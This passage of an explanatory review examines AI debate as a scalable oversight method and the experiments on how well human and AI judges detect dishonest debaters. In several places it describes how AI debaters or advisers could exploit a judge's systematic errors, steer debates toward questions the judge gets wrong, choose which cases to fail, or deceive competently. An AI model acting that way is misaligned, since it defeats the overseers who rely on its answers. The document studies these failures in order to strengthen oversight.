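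Long arguments also require the judge to estimate probabilities very precisely. Barnes and Christiano mapped out two honest arguments and found that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about the final points to side with the honest debater. They thought this was probably unreasonable to expect. Few people can reliably tell 99% from 96%, but the difference matters in a long argument. If an argument has 30 independent steps that must all hold, it is 74% likely to be sound when each step is 99% likely (0.99^30), but only 29% likely when each step is 96% likely (0.96^30).

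Some knowledge may be unsuited to debate altogether. Barnes and Christiano point out that long experience often justifies experts in being 90% sure of something even when they cannot write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

### How newer protocols respond

One response is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that an honest debater can win under such rules with limited computing power. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that the version a person can check may be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short.

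In the prover-estimator debate protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice (the prover) breaks her claim into parts. Bob (the estimator) gives the probability that each part is true, without having to find the flaw. Alice then chooses a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. A person judges only the last small claim. Alice's reward in each round depends on how wrong Bob was, and she gains only if she named the right direction.

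In the factoring example, Bob says that each of Alice's ten claims is 90% likely to be true. If Alice chooses a true one, his estimate is off by ten percentage points. When she divides that claim's range again, he gives each new claim a 99% probability, and his estimate is off by only one point. Alice can't gain much from the flaw because she doesn't know where it is either, and Bob can give her original claim a low probability from the start.

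The protocol's drawback is that it rejects arguments whose conclusions small errors could change, even when those arguments are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be "stable". An argument has stability ρ if making each part wrong with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. When ρ is low, a small chance of error in each part is unlikely to change the conclusion.

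For example, suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug works, and 40 out of 60 do. Someone would have to overturn ten of those 40 to remove the majority. That is one in four, so ρ is 4. If the count were 50 out of 99, overturning a single study would be enough, and ρ would be 50. A proof with 30 essential steps has a ρ of 30. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that AI systems might prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and debate only the claims that depend on uncertain evidence.

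Even under these conditions, the protocol guarantees only that honesty does better on average, so some individual verdicts may be wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee that holds for each question. In its protocol, Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks one of her supporting claims at random, with probabilities chosen to suit the argument. If Alice falsely says that 40 of the 60 studies support her, at least ten of those 40 claims must be false, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of picking a false one. If the debate goes through three such levels, his chance of reaching a false claim is at least 1 in 64, and repeated debates will almost certainly expose Alice.

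These results reduce what the debaters have to do, but they don't make the judge more reliable. Both teams treat a person's answer to the final small question as the truth, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an unsolved problem. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better than theirs if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's verdicts but no knowledge of how they reach them. Further progress would need assumptions about how people judge, which psychologists could test.

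*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for human mistakes in a related setting, where a person checks the claims of a single AI system. Its guarantees depend on how often a check would pass a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. More capable people might make fewer mistakes in carrying out the check, but how often it would pass a false claim depends on the check itself.

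### Why 99% accuracy may not be enough

Suppose a judge is right about 99% of ordinary small questions, and all their mistakes concern one type of question, such as what a medical test result implies about a rare disease. Suppose too that debaters, who earn rewards for winning, learn to steer 30% of debates so that they turn on a question of this type. The judge's error rate is then

0.30 × 100% + 0.70 × 0% = 30%.

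The judge is as able as before but now makes 30 times as many mistakes. A test on 1,000 ordinary questions would not reveal the increase, because the judge would still get only about ten wrong.

A more able judge might be wrong about only 0.5% of ordinary questions. But if debaters could still steer 30% of debates to those questions, the error rate would remain 30%. Greater ability lowers this rate only if the questions the judge still gets wrong are harder to find or harder to work into a debate. The 30% figure is an illustration, not a forecast, because an honest opponent may also steer the debate away from those questions.

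The same problem affects mathematical guarantees about AI systems. UK AISI says that learning theory might one day guarantee that a system succeeds on all but a small fraction of cases, but would normally treat the failures as random. In the worst case for safety, an advanced AI system could choose which cases it fails on.

In an early experiment by Irving and colleagues, debaters found the judge's weak spots, though the judge was an AI and the debate used no language. The judge had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. When the pixels were random, it was right 59.4% of the time, and its mistakes were fairly scattered. When two AI debaters chose the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, accuracy rose to 88.9%, but the successful lies were concentrated on 8s and 9s. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9, probably because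 the rules stopped the honest debater from revealing blank pixels.

In 2025, Irving proposed a partial remedy for human judges' errors. It assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob may also choose a rule that marks up to a fraction ε of questions as untrustworthy, and he can replace the judge's answer to any marked question with any answer he likes.

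If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives any set of errors of that size. In the drug example, suppose the judge would confirm that 40 of the 60 studies support her. If Bob's rule covers five of the 40, Alice still has a majority of 35 to 25. If it covers ten, she loses her majority. Her claim may still be true, but it depends too heavily on judgements that might be wrong.

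A rule that covers every possible question would be too long to write down, so Irving suggests using a frozen copy of Bob to decide case by case whether to mark a question. The developer can test this copy on a sample of questions to check that it doesn't mark too many.

The main objection, which Irving raises himself, is that a "fraction of questions" is undefined until someone specifies the set of questions. If the developer counts the questions people ordinarily meet, a judge is plausibly wrong about only 1% of them. But a debate about an obscure software fault may consist entirely of questions that make up far less than 1% of that set. Bob could then mark every question in the debate, and Alice could never win, even when she was right.

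Suppose the developer instead counts the questions that trained debaters actually ask judges. Bob can then mark only 1% of these questions, so Alice has a fair chance. But in the steering example the judge is wrong about 30% of them, so the protocol's basic assumption is false and Bob can correct only a few of the errors.

Measuring ε is also hard when nobody knows the right answers. A developer could compare judges' verdicts with those of expert teams given much more time, or raise ε until debates stopped settling useful questions and then lower it slightly. The second method would give the most protection possible while keeping debates useful, but that might be less than safety requires.

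### What is left for the judge

Even with good rules, a judge has to follow reasoning about unfamiliar subjects. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that the free functor is therefore unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that its uniqueness follows from the claims both debaters accept.

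The task resembles the syllogism about cigarettes, so people with higher cognitive ability may be better at this part of judging. Barnes and Christiano got poor verdicts from online workers, which they blamed partly on inattention or weak critical reasoning. They began to accept only people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly.

Longer debates are harder to judge. In theory, a judge can reach the right verdict on a debate of 100 statements by looking at only three at a time, just as someone can check a game of Go move by move, but Irving and colleagues suspect that people would make more mistakes this way. Judges also have to apply a rule that may feel unnatural. If Bob makes two points and Alice shows that one of them is misleading, Bob should lose, even if his other point is more moving.

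Some arguments combine many pieces of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack overconfidence. The judge then has to decide whether, say, 80% was too high. This requires mindware, because a judge who has never learned how to combine probabilities can't tell whether they have been combined correctly.

The judge must also be willing to give up a belief. Barnes and colleagues tell judges to assume that at least one debater is honest, so anything both debaters accept counts as true. A judge who thinks that heavy objects always fall faster in a vacuum must drop that belief if neither debater defends it. Irving and colleagues worry that people may not do this, and cite 1997 research in which cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted who was prone to belief bias. Carro and colleagues found that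 debate helped less confident judges more, which fits the idea that firm beliefs interfere with judging. Cognitive ability may not help on moral and political questions, since people with higher ability show as much myside bias as others.

Finally, a judge has to recognise when a point is still unsettled. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters argue about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge could feel sure after each statement and be wrong each time, so their confidence is a poor guide to when the debate should end. Irving and colleagues would let the debate continue until one debater no longer expected to change the judge's mind.

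If time runs out before the debate settles the question, the judge should reward a debater who admits that it is still open and shows why. AI systems will learn to plead ignorance about everything if the judge accepts this too easily, and to bluff if the judge never accepts it. Developers can detect some of these failures by asking for the judge's opinion after every statement. If that opinion is still shifting back and forth at the end, the debate hasn't settled the question.

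## Experiments with judges of opposing arguments

Psychologists had people judge opposing arguments long before AI systems could debate. In 1999, Stanovich and West gave people reasoning problems that many answered differently from the textbooks. They then showed the participants arguments for and against the textbook answer and gave them the problems again to see which way their answers would change.

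Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky proposed in 1974 that the better people understand a sound principle, the more readily they accept it. *Who Is Rational?* (Hitchcock, 2000), a review of Stanovich's book of the same name, explains how Stanovich applied this idea. People who read both arguments should tend to move towards the correct answer, and people who are more able or enjoy thinking more should favour that answer from the start.

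### Sound arguments that didn't persuade

People showed no strong tendency to move towards the textbook answer on two of the problems. One concerned a disease that affects one person in 1,000, and a test that always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. People were asked how likely a randomly chosen person who tests positive is to be ill. Some said over 90%, but the answer is about 2%, because among 1,000 people the test would flag the one who is ill and about 50 who aren't.

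In the other problem, 85% of a city's taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness who is right 80% of the time says a blue taxi caused an accident. Out of 100 taxis, the witness would call 12 of the 15 blue ones blue, but also 17 of the 85 green ones, so the chance that the taxi was blue is 12/29, or 41%. Many people trust the witness and say 80%.

People who wrongly trusted the test or the witness had higher SAT scores than people who gave the textbook answers, a pattern also found with the medical problems of Burgoyne and colleagues. Hitchcock thinks Stanovich never explained this satisfactorily. One clue is that people who gave a low probability of disease made less use of statistics on other problems, such as deciding whether to choose a car based on a large survey or one friend's bad experience. Some of them may have reached the low probability without reasoning well.

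Most readers in Slovic and Tversky's own experiment had also kept their original choices after reading arguments for and against a rule for choosing between gambles. Under the rule, people should ignore any outcome that is the same whichever gamble they take. Readers found the argument against the rule at least as convincing as the argument for it.

Stanovich used the direction in which people changed their answers as evidence of which answer was right. Researchers who study debate can't do that, because they are testing whether arguments move people towards the truth. The disease problem is a warning for them because the correct argument failed to persuade people, even though anyone can check it by counting to 51.

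Other findings are more encouraging. Group discussion improved people's answers to the four-card problem. People with higher SAT scores were also better at judging the quality of arguments without letting their own opinions interfere, with correlations of about .36 and .37 in two experiments. A correlation of .37 means that, of two people, the one with the higher SAT score is the better judge of arguments about 62% of the time.

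### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Early experiments on debate between people or AI systems used questions about long stories. Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran two such experiments in 2022. Some people wrote the arguments and others judged them. Neither a single round of arguments nor a second round of replies significantly improved judges' accuracy.

Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their debaters could read the story and quote from it, but the judges saw only the quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many errors in consultancy happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent can quote the missing passage.

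In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with AI systems in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. People who had neither the story nor a debate were right 60% of the time, compared with 88% for people who read a debate. AI judges were right 48% of the time without a debate and 76% with one.

These gains are large, but we can learn little from them about the judges' skill. Suppose the question is why a captain abandoned ship. Even a brilliant judge can only guess without the story, but a much less able judge can answer if one debater quotes the line in which the captain finds a fuel leak. The judges could also trust the quotations, because a tool checked that they came from the story.

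The debaters' skill also mattered. Michael and colleagues found that debate worked with strong human debaters but not when GPT-4, an OpenAI model, replaced them. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when the AI debaters were optimised to be more persuasive, presumably because persuasiveness helps honest debaters more than dishonest ones. Neither team set out to compare more and less able human judges.

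### Judges with strong beliefs

Unlike judges answering questions about a story, the judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) already had views on their subject, COVID-19. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. These judges decided whether claims about COVID-19 were true, such as a claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They answered before and after taking part in a three-round debate or consultancy with the AI model GPT-4o, which they could question between rounds.

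Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell slightly after consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate helped people with mainstream beliefs and sceptics equally, by about seven percentage points, but consultancy made mainstream judges 7.5 points less accurate and sceptics 5 points more accurate. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, compared with 4.7 points for sceptics, and the paper describes the benefit of debate as greatest for the mainstream group. This contrast may be chance, because the researchers' test of whether belief changed the effect of the format was not statistically significant.

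Consultancy did harm because a single confident adviser could talk judges out of correct answers. About half of the judges who began with the right answer gave it up when the consultant argued against it, while about three-quarters of those who began with the wrong answer changed their minds when the consultant argued for the right one. Judges could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent.

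Debate also improved calibration compared with consultancy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a person's confidence in their answer, from 0 to 1, and the result, which is 1 if they were right and 0 if they were wrong. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so those who heard a consultant did worse than if they had always said 50%.

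Rahman and colleagues gave the debaters scientific sources to cite, so the debaters again had evidence that the judges lacked. Two AI models classified the arguments and found conflicting evidence in about two-thirds of the debates, and little appeal to emotion. This is consistent with much of the gain coming from evidence. Judge skill may also have mattered, because the judges had to decide which of two cited findings answered the claim.

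Carro and colleagues had people judge shorter debates, in which Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued both sides in turns of up to 100 words. Each person judged only one claim and often started with a false belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

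Judges' accuracy rose 16.3 points after the debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%. More than half of that gain would have occurred if the debate had merely made judges drop their misleading beliefs and guess, since guessing would have brought them to 50%. With roughly 90 judges in this part of the experiment, the margin of error on the final figure is about ten points either way, so they may have done no better than chance. Other judges read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is promising but also within the range of chance.

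Majority votes in small groups were less accurate than chance before the debate. After it, they were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when confident judges' votes counted for more. Voting became useful once the debate had moved individual judges towards the correct answer. Group discussion afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

### Why beating consultancy isn't enough

Consultancy is an easy opponent for debate, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Suppose a judge working alone would be right on 70% of questions. In consultancy, the judge accepts the adviser's answer without thinking on 40% of questions and relies on their own judgement for the rest. Their accuracy falls to

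0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 70% = 62%.

If a debate taught this judge nothing, the judge would still score 70%, and debate would appear to beat consultancy by eight percentage points. To find out whether debate helps, researchers also have to measure how well the judge does alone.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a large scale with AI judges. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones: Gemini Pro 1.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the small open model Gemma 7B. The judges answered questions from nine sets, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. For three of the sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see.

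Debate beat consultancy on every set. When the judge could not read the article, debate also beat the judge working alone, but a judge who could read it did at least as well without debate. On the other sets, where debaters and judge had the same information, debate gave a small advantage or none over the judge alone, even when the judge was weaker than the debaters. This is the best evidence that much of the earlier gain came from quoted text rather than better reasoning by the judge.

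Using AI models as judges may understate what debate can do. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers train these models mainly to answer questions directly, so judging a debate is unfamiliar to them. A judge that does badly because it lacks practice might improve with training.

The researchers also let the AI choose which side to argue, as in open consultancy. A lone consultant that chose the wrong answer convinced the judge as often as one that chose the right answer. When the AI had an opponent, judges accepted somewhat fewer correct answers but rejected many more wrong ones. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the aim is to avoid training an AI on its own mistakes.

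Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues which found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the judge still needs to be capable. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that adversarial debate demands a lot of the judge, and proposes that the AI systems instead work together to reduce their disagreement to a simple point the judge can check. With this method, judges' accuracy improved by 12.9% on average, which suggests that a better format can make up for some of a judge's weakness.

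### The same debates with a weaker judge

Researchers can't adjust a human judge's intelligence for an experiment, but they can swap one AI judge for another. The cleanest example is a small experiment from 2026 in which one researcher invented three fictional continents and wrote 106 questions about them with an AI model's help. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, debated each question with access to a description of the continent. The judge was either the same model, which has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or a much smaller Llama with 8 billion.

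The smaller judge model sided with the liar in 18.6% of debates and the larger one in 1.9%. Both read the same debates, and neither saw the description or could have known about the places, which were invented. The difference in their verdicts therefore comes from how well they judged the arguments.

Two features of the experiment may exaggerate this tenfold difference. The larger judge was the same model as the debaters, so it may have easily recognised its own style of honest argument. The dishonest arguments also seem to have been weak. In one published debate, the dishonest debater conceded the other side's main fact, that iron production had overtaken bronze production, and argued only about what it meant.

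The researcher then let the judges check a few facts by picking statements from the debate and asking another AI model whether the description supported them. The table shows that the liar won more often with these checks.

| Facts the judge could check | Liar wins, larger judge | Liar wins, smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

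The two judges went wrong for different reasons. In about 60% of the cases that the larger judge got right without fact-checking but wrong with it, the fact-check misled it. For example, it checked whether the text said that a government had paid a fine "without dispute". The text said that the government had paid but didn't mention a dispute, so the checker answered no, which made the honest debater look unreliable. In about 80% of such cases for the smaller judge, it confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the liar and then trusted the liar.

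More checking eventually helped, and with 20 checks the larger judge made no mistakes in the 39 debates tested. A judge with only a few checks has to choose them well and understand what each answer proves. Human overseers who look up one detail of a long answer face the same difficulty, though nobody has repeated this experiment with people.

### How much a more capable judge gains

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the value of a capable overseer across many AI models and four games. They borrowed the Elo ratings that chess players use, in which

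chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400)).

Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. An overseer rated equal to its opponent wins half the time, one rated 100 points higher wins 64% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. The researchers compared both ratings with the model's general ability, using scores from a website where users vote on which AI answer is better.

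They expected three stages as general ability rises. Below some minimum, a model can't play the game, and extra ability changes nothing. Above the minimum, its rating climbs in a straight line until further ability stops helping. A counting game illustrates the last stage. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who says 16 can always win, because the opponent must then say 17, 18, 19 or 20, all of which leave 21 within reach. The same reasoning shows that 1, 6 and 11 are also winning totals. Greater ability doesn't help a player who already knows these totals.

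The first stage resembles the threshold hypothesis that debate helps only judges above some level of ability. In the counting game, a single piece of mindware can also take a player to the top of the scale.

In the debate game, judges' ratings rose with general ability on three of the four question sets, including the one about common misconceptions. Debaters' ratings stayed flat, as one would expect if a more persuasive liar always faces an equally persuasive opponent. On the fourth set, neither judges nor debaters gained much from being more capable.

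Greater ability helped overseers less in a game where they had to find a fault that another model had hidden in a program. More capable overseers were hardly better at finding the fault, while more capable opponents won much more often. These opponents were better at writing faults that worked, though they didn't hide them more cleverly. If people resemble AI models in this respect, a developer could gain more from recruiting capable debate judges than capable code inspectors.

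Engels and colleagues estimate that when the overseen AI is 400 points ahead in general ability, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate, compared with 9% to 14% in the other three games. The debate figure is close to chance. They modelled the game on that of Kenton and colleagues, whose judges chose between two answers, so random guessing would succeed half the time.

Carro and colleagues ran a more recent test with eight AI judges, all less capable than the debaters. The table shows the results for people and for six of the AI models when the researchers gave them no instructions about what to believe.

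| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B (small open model) | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |

Gemma was fairly accurate without debate, but its accuracy fell to chance when it read the debates. The other two small models also became less accurate, though the declines were not statistically significant. Among the larger models, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. These results roughly fit the threshold hypothesis, but debate had quite different effects on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, whose accuracy without it was within two points of one another. A judge's accuracy without debate is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy with debate.

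### Whether AI judges can stand in for people

Because AI judges are cheap, Carro and colleagues could collect more than 75,000 verdicts from them, compared with only 507 from people. According to their title, humans correct their judgements through debate and weaker AI models do not. This refers to the change in accuracy, not the final accuracy, which was 90% for GPT-5.2 and 58% for people. Many of the people had started out wrong, while most of the AI models already had the right answers, so the models' accuracy could rise only a little but fall a lot.

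To make the comparison closer, the researchers instructed AI judges to hold false general beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before debate to 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. A model that kept its assigned belief may have done so because it was instructed to, whereas a person would have done so out of conviction.

Rahman and colleagues allow a more direct comparison, because they had GPT-4o judge the same debates as their human participants. It was right 69.8% of the time and the people 70.1%, which makes it look like a good substitute. But two judges can have equal scores and make different mistakes. If the errors had been unrelated, the AI and the person would still have agreed whenever both were right or both were wrong:

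0.701 × 0.698 + 0.299 × 0.302 = 58%.

They actually agreed on 67.9% of claims. So the model shared some of the people's errors, but far from all of them.

The researchers then gave the model personas that matched each participant's age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. This raised its accuracy to between 77% and 79%, well above the participants' own, but slightly lowered its agreement with them, to 66.1%. At this higher accuracy, the model would agree with participants about 61% of the time even if its errors were unrelated to theirs. The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges, so we don't know how people with strong views on that subject would respond.

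AI judges are therefore most useful for comparing debate formats and finding ways those formats can fail. They are much less useful for predicting which errors people will make, and debaters trained to win will exploit those errors. A developer who tested a debate format only on AI judges could miss a trick that works on people, or spend months guarding against one that doesn't.

### Missing knowledge and missing ability

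Hiding a story from the judge is meant to simulate a future in which AI systems far surpass us, but it only recreates a lack of information, which a short quotation can supply. Judges may also be unable to follow an argument, such as a proof, even when they can see every line of it. Debate could work very well for judges who lack information and still fail for judges who can't follow the argument, and an experiment with hidden stories would not detect that failure.

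The experiments on invented continents and on many AI judges come closer to varying judges' ability, but models also differ in knowledge and training. To study this in people, researchers would have to measure each judge's reasoning ability and compare it with their verdicts. Recchia and colleagues are among the few who have done so.

Existing data would be of limited help even if the researchers had given their judges an intelligence test. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, each person judged about nine debates. Someone whose true accuracy is 70% will often get five or eight out of nine right by luck alone. Suppose that people's true accuracy has a standard deviation of eight percentage points and correlates .50 with intelligence. With nine debates each and an intelligence test with a reliability of .90, the observed correlation would be only about .22. In a study of 68 people, a correlation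 must be about .24 to be statistically significant, so the study would probably fail to detect a substantial relationship.

If each person judged 50 debates, the same correlation would appear as about .37, and 68 people would usually be enough to detect it. At 11 minutes per debate, each person would spend about nine hours judging.

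## Studies that measured overseers' reasoning and knowledge

Recchia and colleagues had people judge an AI system's answers, gave the same people reasoning tests, and compared the scores. The debate experiments had not included this comparison.

In their first study, 192 online workers each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose these subjects because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered about 75% of test questions in them correctly, and because they expected the questions to be hard for non-specialists. Participants made a first guess, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They knew it was usually but not always right. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions directly, it got exactly three of each participant's four right.

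Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the AI and 71% afterwards. If they had accepted the AI's direct answer every time, they would have scored 75%. Participants then took four reasoning tests.

| Test | Example of what it asks | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Numeracy | How many of 1,000 coin flips will come up heads | .25 |
| Syllogisms | Whether a conclusion follows from its premises | .15 |
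| CRT2, a version of the cognitive reflection test with little arithmetic | How many of a farmer's 15 sheep are left if all but 8 die | Not significant |
| Grid puzzle | Which moves, in which order, collect every star without crossing a monster's line of sight | Not significant |

A correlation of .25 means that the more numerate of two people would be more accurate about 58% of the time. The result for syllogisms is less certain, because its p-value was .04 and, with four tests, one can easily reach that level by chance.

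The CRT2 result fits the view that the original test predicts good judgement mainly because it measures skill with numbers. Most people can do the arithmetic in the sheep question, but many are tempted to answer 7, and resisting that temptation was not associated with better oversight. But the CRT2 has only four questions, so it could have missed a modest link.

Numeracy did not predict the main outcomes when the researchers added it to their regressions, which estimate the effects of several factors at once. This is weaker evidence against an effect of numeracy than it seems. The full regressions for accuracy failed to converge, meaning the software found no stable solution, so the accuracy result comes from simpler follow-up models that combined people's answers from before and after the conversation. Numeracy could hardly have helped anyone guess at Lojban grammar before the conversation,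 so including those early guesses would have diluted any benefit that appeared later.

### What four questions can reveal

Four questions are a poor measure of anyone's skill. A participant who would be right 71% of the time in the long run has about a one-in-four chance of getting all four right, and about a one-in-three chance of getting no more than two. This noise hides part of any real link between numeracy and accuracy. Turning round the earlier formula for unreliable tests gives an estimate of the link without it:

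true correlation ≈ 0.25 / √(0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.51.

Recchia and colleagues didn't report the reliability of the four questions or the numeracy test, so the values of .3 and .8 are assumed. The .8 is plausible for a good short test. Even a three-statement questionnaire on need for cognition, the enjoyment of complex thinking, had a reliability of .88 among 455 people in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026).

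The reliability estimate of .3 is much less certain. It would be correct if people's long-run accuracy had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. If the standard deviation were only 8 points, the reliability would be about .11 and the same calculation would give a true correlation of .83. That is hard to believe, since intelligence and rationality correlated at only .54 in the study by Burgoyne and colleagues. Either the standard deviation is more than 8 points, or chance made the observed correlation of .25 too high.

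Luck could easily have done so. With 192 people, the margin of error on the observed correlation of .25 runs from about .11 to .38. Even if the assumed reliabilities are right, the true correlation could be anywhere from .23 to .77, so the study doesn't show whether numeracy matters a little or a lot for this kind of oversight. Asking each person twenty questions would raise a reliability of .3 to about .68, and a true correlation of .51 would then show up as about .38.

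### When it pays to overrule the AI

Participants did worse than the AI because they were usually wrong when they overruled it. Each participant had one question that the AI had answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 got that question right. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must also have rejected about 103 of the AI's 576 correct answers. In total, they overruled its direct answer about 175 times and were right 41% of the time.

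On two-option questions, an overseer's accuracy is

a + o × (2h − 1),

where a is the AI's accuracy, o is the share of questions on which the overseer overrules it, and h is the share of those decisions that are right. Here this gives 0.75 + 0.23 × (0.82 − 1), or about 71%. Overruling the AI helps only if h is above one half, and when the AI is right three times out of four, that takes considerable skill.

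Some of the 72 successes needed little skill. Recchia and colleagues read the conversations and found that in 20 of them the AI had switched to arguing for the right answer. In another 12, the participant had learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, looked it up elsewhere, or seemed to have clicked the wrong option. In the remaining 40, participants caught the AI contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several exchanges, or both.

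The ability to catch contradictions is useful but may become less so. Recchia and colleagues point out that it would probably fail against an AI that deceives competently or whose mistaken beliefs are consistent with one another.

Recchia and colleagues also tried to help people notice errors by having half the participants first read two arguments written by the AI, one for each answer. This group was right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the AI's 75%. The group that saw no arguments was right 69% of the time, significantly worse than the AI.

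The arguments made people less deferential. On average, talking to the AI multiplied participants' odds on its answer by about 5 if they had seen no arguments and by about 3 if they had. Someone who began 50% sure of the AI's answer would end up 83% sure without the arguments and 74% sure with them. Participants who had seen both arguments were more accurate on the questions that the AI got wrong. But the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, and the overall gain in accuracy from the arguments was not statistically significant.

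Participants who saw the arguments also had slightly worse calibration, because they were underconfident in the AI's answers, most of which were right. The same doubt protects overseers when an AI is often wrong.

### Twenty minutes of research

The online workers had spent only about seven minutes on each question, so Recchia and colleagues gave the next group more time. They recruited 106 freelancers who had already done a short version of the task and paid them $17.50 a question to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI.

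In one question, participants had to choose the Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differed in a single word, "klaku" or "krixa", and GPT-4 explained that the first meant crying and the second screaming. Participants could check this in a dictionary, but questions on surgery and evidence law were harder to check.

Half the freelancers also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. The list didn't help, as participants who received it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%. Experts looked at the lists for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

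Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after their research even when the answer was wrong, though it rose less than when the answer was right. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be correct.

Finding no contradiction is some evidence that the AI is right, but how much depends on how good the search was. Suppose a person who finds no contradiction started out 75% sure of the AI's answer. If they would find a contradiction in 90% of cases where the AI was wrong, and would wrongly think they had found one in 5% of cases where it was right, their confidence should rise to about 97%. If they would catch only 30% of the AI's mistakes, it should rise to only about 80%. A layperson who looks up surgery for 20 minutes is probably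 closer to the second case. To adjust their confidence correctly, they need to ask how likely they were to find a mistake if there was one. Stanovich and West linked this habit to cognitive ability in 1998.

Recchia and colleagues didn't report reasoning tests for this group, but they asked about experience in medicine, law and invented languages. None of it predicted the probability people gave to the correct answers. But the analysis could easily have missed a benefit, because it estimated a single effect of medical experience across all four subjects. A nurse who did much better on the surgery questions, and no better on the other three-quarters, would have raised the average only slightly.

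### How an AI's answer hides differences between people

Another ten freelancers answered the same questions using only web searches, without seeing GPT-4's answers. Recchia and colleagues report that this group averaged 73%, about the same as the people who had the AI's help, but its scores varied far more. The best two freelancers scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%.

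The standard deviation was 12 percentage points in this small group, compared with 4 and 6 points in the two groups that saw GPT-4's answers. Over 48 questions, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4 to 6 points, depending on how much the questions varied in difficulty. So there was little sign that some participants who saw the AI's answers were consistently better judges than others.

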